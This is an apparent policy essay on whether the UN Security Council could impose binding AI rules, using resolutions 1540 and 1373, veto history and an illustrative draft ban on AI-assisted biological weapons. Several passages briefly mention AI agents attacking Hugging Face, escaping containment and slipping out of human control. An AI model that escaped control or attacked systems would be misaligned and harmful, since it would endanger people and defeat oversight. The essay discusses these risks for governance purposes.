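### When would AI be a threat to the peace?

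The Charter gives the Council wide discretion in deciding what threatens the peace. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the Council must still stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. Within those limits, the Council has identified threats to the peace well beyond armed conflict.

On 18 September 2014, the Security Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told members that cases were doubling every three weeks, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). Global Observatory reported that the Council had never before found a health problem to be such a threat, and that a record 134 countries co-sponsored the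 resolution.

No government or armed group had caused the outbreak. The Council based its finding on the likely effects, such as civil unrest and the loss of progress that the worst-affected countries had made in building peace. By this reasoning, an AI system acting without human direction could also be a threat to the peace if it might destabilise a country, even though nobody intended the harm.

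The Ebola resolution is a weaker precedent for imposing duties. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, and it only encouraged, called on and urged states to act. The resolution uses the word "decides" once, to keep the subject on the Council's agenda. The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had also written to the Secretary-General to ask for a comprehensive international response. A resolution ordering the United States or China to supervise its AI companies would probably not follow a similar request from that country.

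The Council has not clarified how Article 39 applies to AI. *Aware but Unwired*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, recommends that it do so. How the article applies is likely to depend on the kind of danger.

**AI help with a biological weapon** would be the easiest case, because the Council already affirmed in resolution 1540 that the proliferation of biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. It also expressed grave concern that non-state actors might acquire such weapons. A terrorist who uses an AI model to learn how to make a pathogen more infectious poses the same threat, so the Council could repeat its earlier finding and add AI to the text.

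The Council also would not have to wait for an attack. In the 2004 debate, Pakistan argued that the danger of non-state actors acquiring these weapons might be real but was not imminent, and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. The Council adopted the resolution anyway, and Pakistan voted for it. But the UN Security Council's record of the debate shows that Britain could cite the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo metro and the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Supporters of an AI resolution would have to rely more on what models can do in tests.

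**A cyberattack by AI agents** could qualify as a threat if the damage were serious enough. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face seems a poor basis for such a finding, since the agents obtained only limited private data from one company. An attack that shut down hospitals or electricity in several countries would be a stronger basis. As with Ebola, the Council could find a threat without first deciding who was to blame. It could then require all states to make developers contain their agents and report escapes, which would be useful whether a government, a criminal or a failed test had caused the attack.

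**Training a dangerous model** is the hardest case. Article 39 does not require that anyone has already been harmed, and in resolution 1540 the Council was concerned with the spread of a capability, whether or not anyone had used it. But a nuclear warhead is clearly a weapon, while the same AI model might help one user design a vaccine and another design a pathogen. The developer also holds most of the evidence about what its model can do, and the Council has no laboratory of its own to test the model.

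Governments also disagree about how well the risks are understood. At the Council's first AI meeting, in July 2023, Russia doubted that enough was known about them to treat AI as a source of global instability, Deccan Herald reported. A finding would be easier to defend if it covered only a narrow activity, such as training a model and leaving it open to theft after tests had shown that it could substantially help with biological weapons. The Council could probably make such a finding lawfully, but its members seem unlikely to do so without a serious incident or a scientific assessment that most of them trust.

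### A worked example: biological weapons made with AI

Dario Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons fits the legislative route best, because it can build on resolution 1540. The following illustrative draft rewrites the core of that resolution for AI. No government has proposed it.

*The Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the Charter,*

1. *Decides* that no State shall supply AI models, computing power or technical advice to a non-State actor that is trying to make or acquire biological weapons.
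2. *Decides* that every State shall make it a crime for a non-State actor to use an AI model to make or acquire biological weapons, or for any person knowingly to help it do so.
3. *Decides* that every State shall require developers within its jurisdiction to test frontier AI models, before release, for their ability to assist in making biological weapons, to block such assistance, to protect the models from theft, and to report serious failures to a national authority.
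4. *Decides* to establish a committee of all Council members, and *calls upon* States to report to it within six months on what they have done.
5. *Decides* that this resolution does not alter the obligations of parties to the Biological Weapons Convention.

#### Terms that would need a definition

Resolution 1540 does not define "biological weapon." The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Using that wording would let a vaccine laboratory keep consulting an AI model about anthrax.

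*Assistance.* A chatbot that explains how bacteria grow helps biology students and could also help a terrorist. A workable definition of assistance would cover only help that lets a person do substantially more with the model than with textbooks and a search engine. Governments would then have to agree on how to measure the difference, and as the company heads told the Council in September 2026, common standards for such tests do not yet exist.

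The Council could define a *frontier AI model* by the amount of computing power used to train it. That is fairly easy to measure, but the threshold would go out of date as developers learned to get more from the same computers. It might also miss a small model trained mainly on biological data. A definition based on what a model can do would follow the danger more closely, but a developer might not know whether the rule applied until it had tested the model. The Council could let the committee revise the threshold, though members that dislike open-ended mandates would probably resist.

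Resolution 1540's definition of "non-state actor" covers an "individual or entity". An AI agent is not an individual, and it is doubtful whether software is an entity. If agents began ordering dangerous genetic material with no human directing them, the draft's second paragraph might not apply to anyone. The Council could avoid this by making an agent's operator responsible for what the agent does.

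In resolution 1373, the Council limited the crime of collecting money for terrorism to people who intended the money for terrorist acts or knew it would be used for them. Paragraph 2 of resolution 1540 has no such condition. If a rule for AI developers also lacked one, a company might commit a crime because a user had tricked its chatbot into giving a dangerous answer. Requiring intent or knowledge would avoid this, but careless companies would then escape the criminal law, and the regulatory duties in paragraph 3 would have to deal with them.

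*Within its jurisdiction.* A company may have its headquarters in one country, train its model in another and sell access in a hundred more. If each government assumed that another was responsible, nobody would test the model. The draft could give the main responsibility to the state where the developer is based and secondary responsibility to the state where the computers are.

The draft would have to define "release." Some developers sell access to a model that stays on their own servers, and can withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, and cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The draft would have to say whether giving a model to a few business customers, or using it inside the company, also counts as a release. If it left out internal use, a developer could run a dangerous model for months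 without testing it.

#### What states would have to enact

The United States hosts several frontier developers, so complying with paragraph 3 would be its main task. American law already makes it a crime to develop biological weapons, so Congress might need to change little to satisfy paragraph 2. For paragraph 3, Congress would have to make testing a legal duty, empower an authority to examine models before release, and set penalties. That authority would need specialists in both AI and biology. It would also need secure premises, because a detailed record of a failed test could help someone make a weapon. China would need to check its own rules against the same requirements.

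A state with no frontier developers, such as Costa Rica, would have much less to do. It could add AI to an existing law on biological weapons and name an authority to receive reports. It would still need a basic testing rule in case a developer moved there, and some control over local data centres that rent out computing power. It might also need to supervise companies that download and modify published models, since they could remove the safeguards.

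The main advantage of binding every state would be to stop companies from moving their riskiest work to countries without rules, which they could do if only the United States and China regulated developers. When the Council adopted resolution 1540, the United States similarly argued that all states needed adequate controls, including states outside the relevant treaties.

However, even light duties can take a small administration a long time. Costa Rica held a workshop to prepare its national plan for resolution 1540 in April 2026, 22 years after the Council adopted the resolution. More than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

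#### How much resolution 1540 already covers

The first paragraph of the draft adds almost nothing, because resolution 1540 already prohibits "any form of support", which would include computing power. The second adds little, because a law that properly implements resolution 1540 makes it illegal to develop a biological weapon or help someone else do so, whether the person uses a textbook, a laboratory or a chatbot.

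Resolution 1540 requires states to control technology that could be used to design or make biological weapons, but only if that technology is covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or appears on a national control list. A government could therefore put the weights of certain AI models on its own list without any new Council decision. It would then have good reason to treat the security and export of those weights as matters under the resolution. But the Council only "calls upon" states to develop control lists, so other governments would not have to do the same.

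Export and security controls would also leave a large gap. They might stop a thief from copying a model or a company from sending one to a dangerous buyer, but they would not make the company test the model or stop the model from answering a dangerous question from a customer in the company's own country. A new resolution would therefore still be useful, even though resolution 1540 already prohibits what the terrorist would be doing.

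### Should the Council be making law?

India objected to this use of the Council's powers the day before the vote on resolution 1540. In a letter to the Council's president, India's ambassador wrote that the Council was increasingly assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter did not envisage. India supported the aim of keeping weapons from terrorists but would not accept outside standards that conflicted with its constitution or infringed its sovereignty (Nambiar, 2004, *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*).

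Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, made the objection in more detail. He argued that the Council could not legislate for the world and that only negotiations between equal states could create such duties. He also thought the Council unsuited to the subject because the five members with a veto all kept nuclear weapons. They would be writing rules for others that they could never be made to follow. The same complaint would arise over AI, since the United States and China host the leading developers and could each block a text that went against their interests.

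Legal scholars have been more willing to accept Council legislation. Paul Szasz, a former UN legal official, argued in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002) that resolution 1373 created general rules of a kind that states normally make by treaty. Treaties were often too slow, so he welcomed this as long as the Council used the power prudently. Stefan Talmon, in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), also accepted the power, but only if the new duties serve international peace and security and are proportionate to the threat. He thought they should also reflect the general will of UN members.

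The sponsors of resolution 1540 answered the objection mostly by pointing to the resolution's wording. France told the Council that the text set goals and left each state free to choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. Britain argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and that governments should not have to wait for a treaty that might take years or never come. Spain openly described the Council as "legislating for the entire international community", and therefore concluded that the Council should consult non-members and try to act by consensus.

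Akram eventually voted for the resolution. He said that it filled a gap in international law and left specific legislation to states, and he hoped states would soon negotiate treaties to replace it. His vote shows that consultation can persuade a sceptical government, although the sponsors had to narrow the text to win his support.

These replies work better for some AI rules than for others. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would fill a gap left by an existing treaty, much as resolution 1540 did, and nearly every state has already accepted that such weapons are illegal. But no worldwide treaty covers loss of control over AI. If the Council ordered all states to license frontier models, or to stop training models above a certain size, it would be writing the basic rules itself, and India's objection would be much stronger.

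China's position in 2023 suggests that a loosely written resolution would also be more likely to pass. At the Council's first meeting on AI, China's ambassador resisted a set of global laws and wanted international bodies to leave countries room to develop their own rules, according to Deccan Herald. A resolution that set a goal, such as preventing AI models from helping to make biological weapons, would leave countries more room than one that prescribed particular tests.

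### Vague duties

The freedom that reassured governments in 2004 also made their duties vague. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" laws and controls, but sets no standard for judging whether a law is appropriate or effective. Akram asked what "related materials" meant, and who would judge whether a missile or drone had been specially designed to deliver a weapon. The definition of "related materials" refers to "relevant" arrangements without naming them, and some groups that draw up export control lists have limited membership.

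For AI, a phrase like "appropriate effective testing" would let one government require months of independent examination and another accept a one-page statement from the developer. Both could report to the committee that they had complied. A state could even set a very low standard to attract companies.

Vague wording can also help governments abuse their power. Resolution 1373 requires states to punish terrorist acts severely but does not define terrorism, and it mentions human rights only in a paragraph about refugees. A government could therefore call its opponents terrorists and claim to be carrying out a Council order by prosecuting them. Under a similarly vague AI resolution, a government might cite "AI safety" to force companies to hand over users' conversations, or to ban software that its critics use.

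The Council could reduce both problems by setting a minimum standard in the resolution, for example that someone independent of the developer must carry out the tests. It could also limit the duty to biological weapons and require governments to respect human rights when carrying it out. More detail would make the text harder to negotiate and cause it to become outdated sooner. A sensible compromise would be to put the lasting duty in the resolution and let a technical body revise the tests, provided that states agreed beforehand on who would appoint its members.

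### How well have states complied?

By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report on resolution 1540, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The total had already reached 185 when Mozambique reported during the committee's last comprehensive review, which ended in 2022, according to a United Nations account from the time. The committee wrote to the remaining eight states again in September 2025, its chair told an open briefing the following month (1540 Committee, 2025).

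A first report is weak evidence that a state has changed its law, because it can also list measures that the government only intends to take. Other figures give a less flattering picture:

| Measure | Number of states |
|---|---|
| First report submitted (March 2026) | 185 |
| National contact point named (March 2026) | 157 |
| National action plan or list of priorities submitted (August 2025) | 48 |
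| Request for assistance made (August 2025) | 24 |

The August 2025 figures come from the chair's briefing to the Council, as reported by the United Nations. Action plans are voluntary, so a state without one may still have good laws. But progress has also been slow on export controls, which are a central duty under resolution 1540. Only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had enacted national export control laws by 2026, according to UNODA.

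Part of the reason is that many governments lack lawyers, laboratories or trained customs officers. In March 2026, Council members pointed to uneven capacities and limited access to technical help, especially in developing countries. The committee can connect governments that need help with governments that offer it, but it has no large budget for building licensing offices.

The committee also depends on agreement among Council members. In March 2026 it had six of its nine experts, and members had not appointed its new chair because they were still negotiating who should lead the Council's committees. The experts need the committee's approval for their proposals, and any member can object. The United States complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. Russia insisted that the experts work under the committee's strict direction.

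An AI committee with the same rules would have similar trouble. If its experts wanted to visit a country to learn how officials there tested frontier models, any Council member could block the trip, including one that hosted a rival developer or opposed international scrutiny of AI companies.

The number of reports would matter less under an AI resolution than it does under resolution 1540. Dangerous chemicals and equipment can pass through almost any port, so a weak customs office anywhere is a problem. Only a few countries host frontier AI developers, so an AI resolution could do a lot of good even if many other states reported late.

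These figures can obscure a practical benefit of Resolution 1540, which gives a ministry that wants better controls a legal reason to ask its parliament for them, and gives foreign governments a reason to ask why they are missing. Britain argued before the vote that a Chapter VII basis would give states more authority to introduce strong domestic measures. A health or technology ministry could use an AI resolution in the same way if its government preferred not to regulate developers.

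### The 2027 review as an opening

Resolution 2663 of November 2022 requires the 1540 Committee to complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027. In December 2025, the committee adopted a paper on how to conduct the review. According to UNODA, it has begun updating its matrices, the tables that record what each state has done, and has invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026.

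The review concerns how states implement resolution 1540, so it cannot create new duties for them. The 2021–22 review also covered help for states, cooperation with other organisations and outreach. Within that scope, the committee could ask governments whether their laws against biological weapons cover help from an AI model, and whether they have considered putting any models on their control lists. In its latest reporting period, the committee published its first voluntary technical guide on national export controls, and it could publish a similar guide for AI models without a new resolution.

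People who work on resolution 1540 have begun to discuss the risks from AI. On 24 March 2026, Japan and the Philippines held a forum on export controls in Manila, where the risks from AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were a central theme. A UNODA official explained the resolution's requirements to the participants, including governments and companies. On 16 March, all Council members had stressed that the resolution was still relevant amid rapid technological change.

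The Council has endorsed earlier reviews in the resolutions that followed them. After 2027, a resolution could build on the review's findings by stating that "related materials" include AI models with specified biological capabilities, or by requiring all states to make developers test for those capabilities. Either step would be easier to negotiate than a general resolution on AI safety, because members would be extending a duty they already accept. But the committee works by consensus, so a government that wanted AI in the review would have to persuade all the other Council members, including the United States, before the review ended.

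## Would the five permanent members allow it?

All five permanent members voted for resolutions 1373 and 1540, so they do not object in principle to the Council making rules for every state. Whether they would do the same for AI depends on what they would have to give up. Russia vetoed two drafts, one in 2021 and one in 2024, even though they would have required very little of any government.

### What a veto can do

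Any permanent member can veto a new duty before it comes into force. Suppose a draft resolution under Chapter VII ordered every state to stop its companies from releasing AI models that had failed a safety test. The United States could veto it to protect OpenAI, or China to protect DeepSeek.

The threat of a veto is often enough to stop a resolution, so the number of vetoes cast understates the veto's effect. In 2020 Germany and nine other Council members prepared a resolution on climate change and security, but strong resistance from China, Russia and the United States kept it from reaching a vote, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021).

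A veto can also end monitoring that already exists. From 2009, a panel of eight experts investigated breaches of the Council's sanctions on North Korea, and the Council renewed the panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years. In March 2024, the United States proposed another renewal. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia's representative argued that the sanctions had failed and that the panel was repeating biased Western information. The American representative replied that the panel had begun to report on Russia's violations, and South Korea's representative suggested that Russia had used the veto to avoid being caught.

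According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024, but the sanctions remained binding and the Council's sanctions committee continued its work. After that, the panel's independent experts no longer checked whether states were complying.

Experts who monitored an AI resolution would be in the same position if their mandate needed renewing. If they reported that a permanent member had let a developer skip required tests, that member could veto the next renewal. The drafters could leave out an expiry date, and a permanent member that valued the monitoring could then veto any attempt to end it. But an open-ended mandate would make the resolution harder to pass. In the North Korea debate, Russia complained that the sanctions had no end date, and China said that sanctions should not be "indefinite".

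### Nuclear weapons in space, April 2024

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans its parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. In February 2024, the United States accused Russia of developing a way to attack satellites with nuclear weapons. President Vladimir Putin called the accusation "unfounded", according to Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024). The United States and Japan then proposed a resolution.

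Their draft, published by the UN Security Council (2024), was mild. It affirmed the treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. The call went slightly further than the treaty, but only as a request. The draft used the word "decides" once, to keep the subject on the Council's agenda.

Russia and China wanted to add a paragraph calling on states to keep all weapons out of space and to negotiate binding treaties that others could reliably verify. The amendment received seven votes in favour, two short of the nine it needed, with seven against and one abstention. Thirteen members then voted for the draft itself, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

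According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024), Russia's ambassador defended the veto by arguing that the ban had been in force for 57 years, and that repeating it while ignoring other weapons was like putting a roof on a house before building the walls. He also accused the sponsors of trying to make Russia look as if it was violating its treaty obligations. China agreed with what the draft said about the treaty but found it incomplete, and preferred to discuss space weapons in specialised forums open to all states. The American ambassador asked why a country that was following the rules would refuse to reaffirm them.

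The draft did largely repeat existing law, and the American ambassador said that the veto left Russia's treaty obligations unchanged. But because the draft followed an American accusation, Russia could reasonably see voting for it as a concession. An AI resolution could fail in the same way. If the resolution responded to the attack on Hugging Face by condemning companies that lose control of their agents, the United States might see it as condemning OpenAI, even if it only repeated what OpenAI had already promised to do.

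The arguments against the Russian and Chinese amendment are also relevant to AI. Japan said that the treaty Russia and China wanted would be impossible to verify and would not cover missiles fired at satellites from the ground. In 2018, the United States had argued that many space systems have both civilian and military uses, so nobody could write a satisfactory definition of a space weapon, and that inspecting satellites in orbit was not feasible. AI models also have both kinds of use. But inspectors can visit a data centre much more easily than a satellite, so the verification argument is weaker for AI than the definition argument.

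On 20 May 2024, Russia put forward its own draft, which included the failed amendment. UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council* reports that the vote was again seven to seven with one abstention. The draft fell short of the nine votes it needed, so no veto was necessary. A permanent member that wants an AI resolution therefore also needs support from elected members, many of which come from developing countries.

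### Climate and security, December 2021

The climate draft is a closer comparison for a general resolution on AI, because it would have had the Council treat a broad scientific subject as a security matter. Ireland and Niger wrote it, and 113 states co-sponsored it. Under the draft, the Council would have asked the Secretary-General to report within two years on how climate change affected security in places already on its agenda, and to include climate risks in the UN's conflict-prevention strategies. The Council would also have encouraged peacekeeping missions to employ specialists, but it would not have required any country to reduce its emissions.

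On 13 December 2021, twelve members voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Before the vote, Russia, India and China had sent nearly identical letters arguing that there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns". They thought the subject belonged in the UN's climate treaty process, where every state had a seat.

Russia's ambassador described the draft as a "ticking time bomb", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021). He argued that because climate change affects every country, the Council could use it as a pretext to put almost any country on its agenda. Two weeks earlier, his deputy had warned that the Council might eventually apply Chapter VII to the subject. Russia therefore objected more to what the draft's requests might lead to than to the requests themselves.

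India objected for different reasons. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, its ambassador said that rich countries had not provided the climate finance they had promised, and that the draft would hand responsibility to a body that did not reflect developing countries' interests. Kenya voted in favour but did not co-sponsor the draft, because it saw profound risks in passing it without broad agreement.

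Most of these arguments would work against an AI resolution too. Governments could dispute the science, object to the Council as the forum and warn that a resolution could lead to intervention later. Developing countries could complain about receiving restrictions instead of access to the technology. The objection to the forum should be weaker for AI, because there is no worldwide AI safety treaty that could handle the subject instead. But the General Assembly now has a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, and opponents could point to those.

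The United States also quickly changed its position on the climate draft, resisting the 2020 version under Trump and voting for the 2021 version under President Joe Biden. A change of president could similarly end American opposition to an AI resolution, or bring it back.

### Why some resolutions pass unanimously

| Text | Whom it was aimed at | Recent shock | Cost to the permanent members | Result |
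|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 on terrorism (2001) | Terrorists and those who finance them | The attacks of 11 September | Mostly changes to domestic law | Unanimous |
| Resolution 1540 on weapons (2004) | Non-state actors seeking weapons of mass destruction | Exposure of the Khan network | Domestic controls, but no limits on their own arsenals | Unanimous |
| Climate and security (2021) | Nobody in particular | No single event | A precedent for intervention, in Russia's view | Russian veto |
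| Nuclear weapons in space (2024) | States, and Russia by implication | An American accusation that Russia denied | For Russia, the appearance of accepting the accusation | Russian veto |

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 targeted enemies the permanent members shared, followed recent shocks, and did not restrict the members' own armed forces. The two failed drafts would have imposed even fewer duties, so imposing few duties is not enough to get a draft adopted. A permanent member also considers whom the text seems to accuse and how the Council might use it later.

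Relations between the permanent members also matter, and they were much better in 2001 and 2004 than after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Four texts are too few to separate the effect of those relations from the effect of each text's subject. Even a text as narrow as resolution 1540 might be harder to pass today.

AI-assisted bioterrorism comes close to the conditions of 2004, because all five governments would consider the terrorist an enemy. Loss of control does not come close, because the most likely source of a runaway system is a company in the United States or China, and the Council would have to make rules for a permanent member's own industry. Even a disaster might not lead to binding rules. If an American company's AI agents shut down hospitals in France and India, pressure for such rules would grow, but the United States would also have more reason to avoid a resolution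 that assigned blame.

### What each permanent member wants

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in", and to watch it through the Department of Justice. He also compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming, and announced that his government would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*.

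The speech did not reject government power over AI companies. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump wrote on social media earlier that month that his administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them, and singled out Amodei. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. The administration seems willing to restrict a developer when it chooses, but unwilling to let anyone else require it to, as a binding Council decision would.

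But Trump is willing to use the Council for his own plans. In the same speech, he thanked it for endorsing his Gaza peace plan, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). Washington might accept an AI resolution that it wrote and could present as spreading American rules to other countries.

**China** has more to gain from international rules, because they could limit American dominance. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, and at the White House in September he said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep it under human control. China also regulates AI heavily at home. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services offered to the public that can influence opinion, so a duty to make companies test their models would be a smaller change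 for China than for the United States.

But China might not accept every binding rule, even though it supports UN governance. Roytburg reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures before the September meetings, and that neither China nor the United States joined them. China would probably object to foreign inspectors in its data centres and to a limit on computing power that froze it in second place. It abstained on the climate draft, the space draft and the North Korea panel, but Russia vetoed all three and would have done so however China voted. On AI, China would have more at stake and might have to cast the veto itself.

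**Russia** has no developer to match the leading American and Chinese ones, so a limit on frontier models would barely affect its companies and might slow its rivals. It objects mainly to the Council's role, as it did over climate change. In November 2026 it took an AI resolution to a General Assembly committee instead of the Council, and excluded military uses from it, according to the Russian site CNews. Russia would probably veto any text that let outside experts investigate its military AI or gave the Council a new reason to discuss Russia's conduct. It could also withhold its vote from an otherwise harmless resolution to win concessions on something else.

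**Britain and France** are the least likely to use their vetoes, which neither has done since 1989. Both want international rules, but they can also pursue them elsewhere. Britain will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and it works by consensus, so any of them can hold up a text. Its declarations are voluntary, so they are easier to accept but could only help prepare for a binding decision.

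France has promoted its call for a framework both in the Council and at international summits. When it hosted an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. So even France and Britain do not always agree on wording, although Britain's position in 2026 was much closer to France's.

### Which rules could pass?

#### A ban aimed at non-state actors

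This is the most plausible binding rule because it would extend resolution 1540, would not restrict the permanent members' armed forces, and would target people whom none of them wants to defend. Trump might see it as his own cause, since he told the General Assembly in 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of AI.

There is still a good argument that the United States would refuse. It could fear that a narrow AI ban would give the Council a permanent role in regulating the industry, just as Russia feared that a mild climate resolution would lead to coercion. The sponsors could reassure the United States by dropping any duty for developers to test their models and block dangerous answers, but resolution 1540 already covers most of what would be left.

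A ban on terrorists' use of AI could probably pass if the United States sponsored it or if a serious attack made it embarrassing to oppose. A version that also required developers to test their models would be less likely to pass. It would need to let each government choose its own tests and regulator, and even then the current American administration would probably resist.

#### Notification of incidents

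Governments benefit from hearing about other countries' accidents, even when they distrust each other. Resolution 1373 already requires states to take steps against terrorism, including early warning, and the United States and China have discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. A Council rule could require similar warnings to any country that an escaped AI agent had reached.

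However, a notification can reveal a security weakness or a secret operation. If an intelligence agency had been using the agent, its government would have a strong reason not to report it. The two leading AI powers might also prefer a private channel between themselves, because a Council committee would let rivals and smaller states ask questions. The end of the North Korea panel suggests that permanent members are especially wary of reports about their own conduct.

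The permanent members are therefore more likely to accept a duty to warn the affected state, with each government deciding what to keep secret, than a public register overseen by independent experts. The Council might begin by requesting such warnings, which would establish a procedure that a later resolution could make compulsory.

#### Limits on the permanent members' own training runs

A limit on how large or capable a model developers may train would do more to prevent loss of control than either of the other rules, but it is the least likely to pass. The United States would have to give up some of the freedom it believes keeps it ahead, and China would have to trust that American companies were not secretly exceeding the limit. Each could use its veto to protect its companies and armed forces.

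The best argument that they might agree comes from the Cold War. In September 2026, Guterres told the General Assembly that strategic rivals in that period had recognised a need to manage "shared existential risks", according to Gulf News. If both governments came to believe that a more capable model might escape human control, they would have much less to gain from building it first. They would still need reliable ways to check on each other, which the Council could not supply.

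The permanent members could try to limit other countries' AI training but not their own, much as resolution 1540 left their nuclear weapons alone. But seven elected members could block such a resolution by withholding their votes, and developing countries would have good reason to do so. The United States and China would almost certainly have to agree on any limit that applied to them before the Council voted.

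### What remains after a veto

Since 2022, every veto has led to a debate in the General Assembly unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. The Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) requires its president to convene the meeting within ten working days. It also lets the state that cast the veto speak early and invites the Council to send a report at least 72 hours beforehand. Liechtenstein proposed the rule. The United States, Britain and France were among its co-sponsors, but China and Russia were not, according to the United Nations.

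The Assembly cannot overturn the veto or adopt the blocked draft as a binding decision. In the debate after the space veto, speakers called for a binding agreement to keep space peaceful, according to the United Nations' *‘Outer Space Should Never Be an Arena for Militarization’*, but the debate did not create one. If the United States vetoed an AI resolution, it would face complaints from other countries and would probably want to defend its vote in public. Those complaints might matter to a government that wants support for its technology abroad, but they are unlikely to change a decision about a major national interest.

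The Assembly's 1950 resolution *Uniting for peace* gives it a somewhat larger role when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including armed force if there is a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If it is not in session, it can meet within 24 hours at the request of a majority of UN members or of nine of the Council's fifteen members (originally seven of eleven). The Council members' request is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

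If a permanent member vetoed a resolution on AI, the General Assembly could recommend, normally by a two-thirds majority, that governments require safety tests, share warnings about escaped AI agents, or refuse to sell chips to a particular developer. Governments that already wanted to act could use the recommendation to coordinate their national laws, but the United States and China would remain legally free to ignore it. The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice whether existing law already requires a state to stop its developers from endangering other countries, though the Court's opinion would not be binding either.

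## Can a deal made outside the UN become a Council decision?

If the governments with the most at stake settle a problem among themselves, the Security Council can endorse their agreement in a resolution. A permanent member is unlikely to veto a text it helped to write. The Council endorsed such agreements on Syria's chemical weapons in 2013 and Iran's nuclear programme in 2015. For AI, the nearest counterpart is a channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 for telling each other about AI incidents.

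### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The United States blamed the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and prepared air strikes. Russia, Assad's ally, wanted to prevent the strikes and proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons.

The American secretary of state, John Kerry, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September. It gave Syria a week to list its chemical weapons and until mid-2014 to get rid of them. Their agreement could not legally bind Syria, but on the same day Syria filed its papers to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons.

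The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, then supplied the details. On 27 September its executive council gave Syria until 1 November to destroy its equipment for making and filling the weapons. It also allowed inspectors to visit undeclared sites identified by another member of the convention.

A few hours later, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118. The Council decided that Syria must comply with the whole OPCW decision, which was attached as an annex, and must give inspectors unrestricted access. It relied on Article 25 and did not declare that it was acting under Chapter VII. Under the Namibia opinion, Article 25 is enough to make a decision binding.

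The resolution also bound countries that had not taken part in the Geneva talks. Every state had to ban its nationals from obtaining chemical weapons, or related equipment and assistance, from Syria.

The Council decided to "impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria broke the resolution. It would still have had to choose those measures in a new resolution, which Russia could have vetoed.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Despite the civil war, the last of them left the country in June 2014, later than planned. By January 2016, contractors and governments had destroyed the whole declared stockpile, partly on an American ship. But OPCW experts kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, and after Assad fell in December 2024, the organisation estimated that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in chemical weapons work.

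The Council never imposed the measures it had threatened. In 2016, investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian government forces had attacked towns with chlorine. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions. That April, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigators held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. Syria had a binding duty throughout, but the agreement between Washington and Moscow that had put pressure on it in 2013 no longer existed.

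### Iran's nuclear programme

Iran reached its nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed, among other limits, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, far below the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect its facilities, and the other parties would lift sanctions. The governments did not sign the text, which describes their undertakings as voluntary measures.

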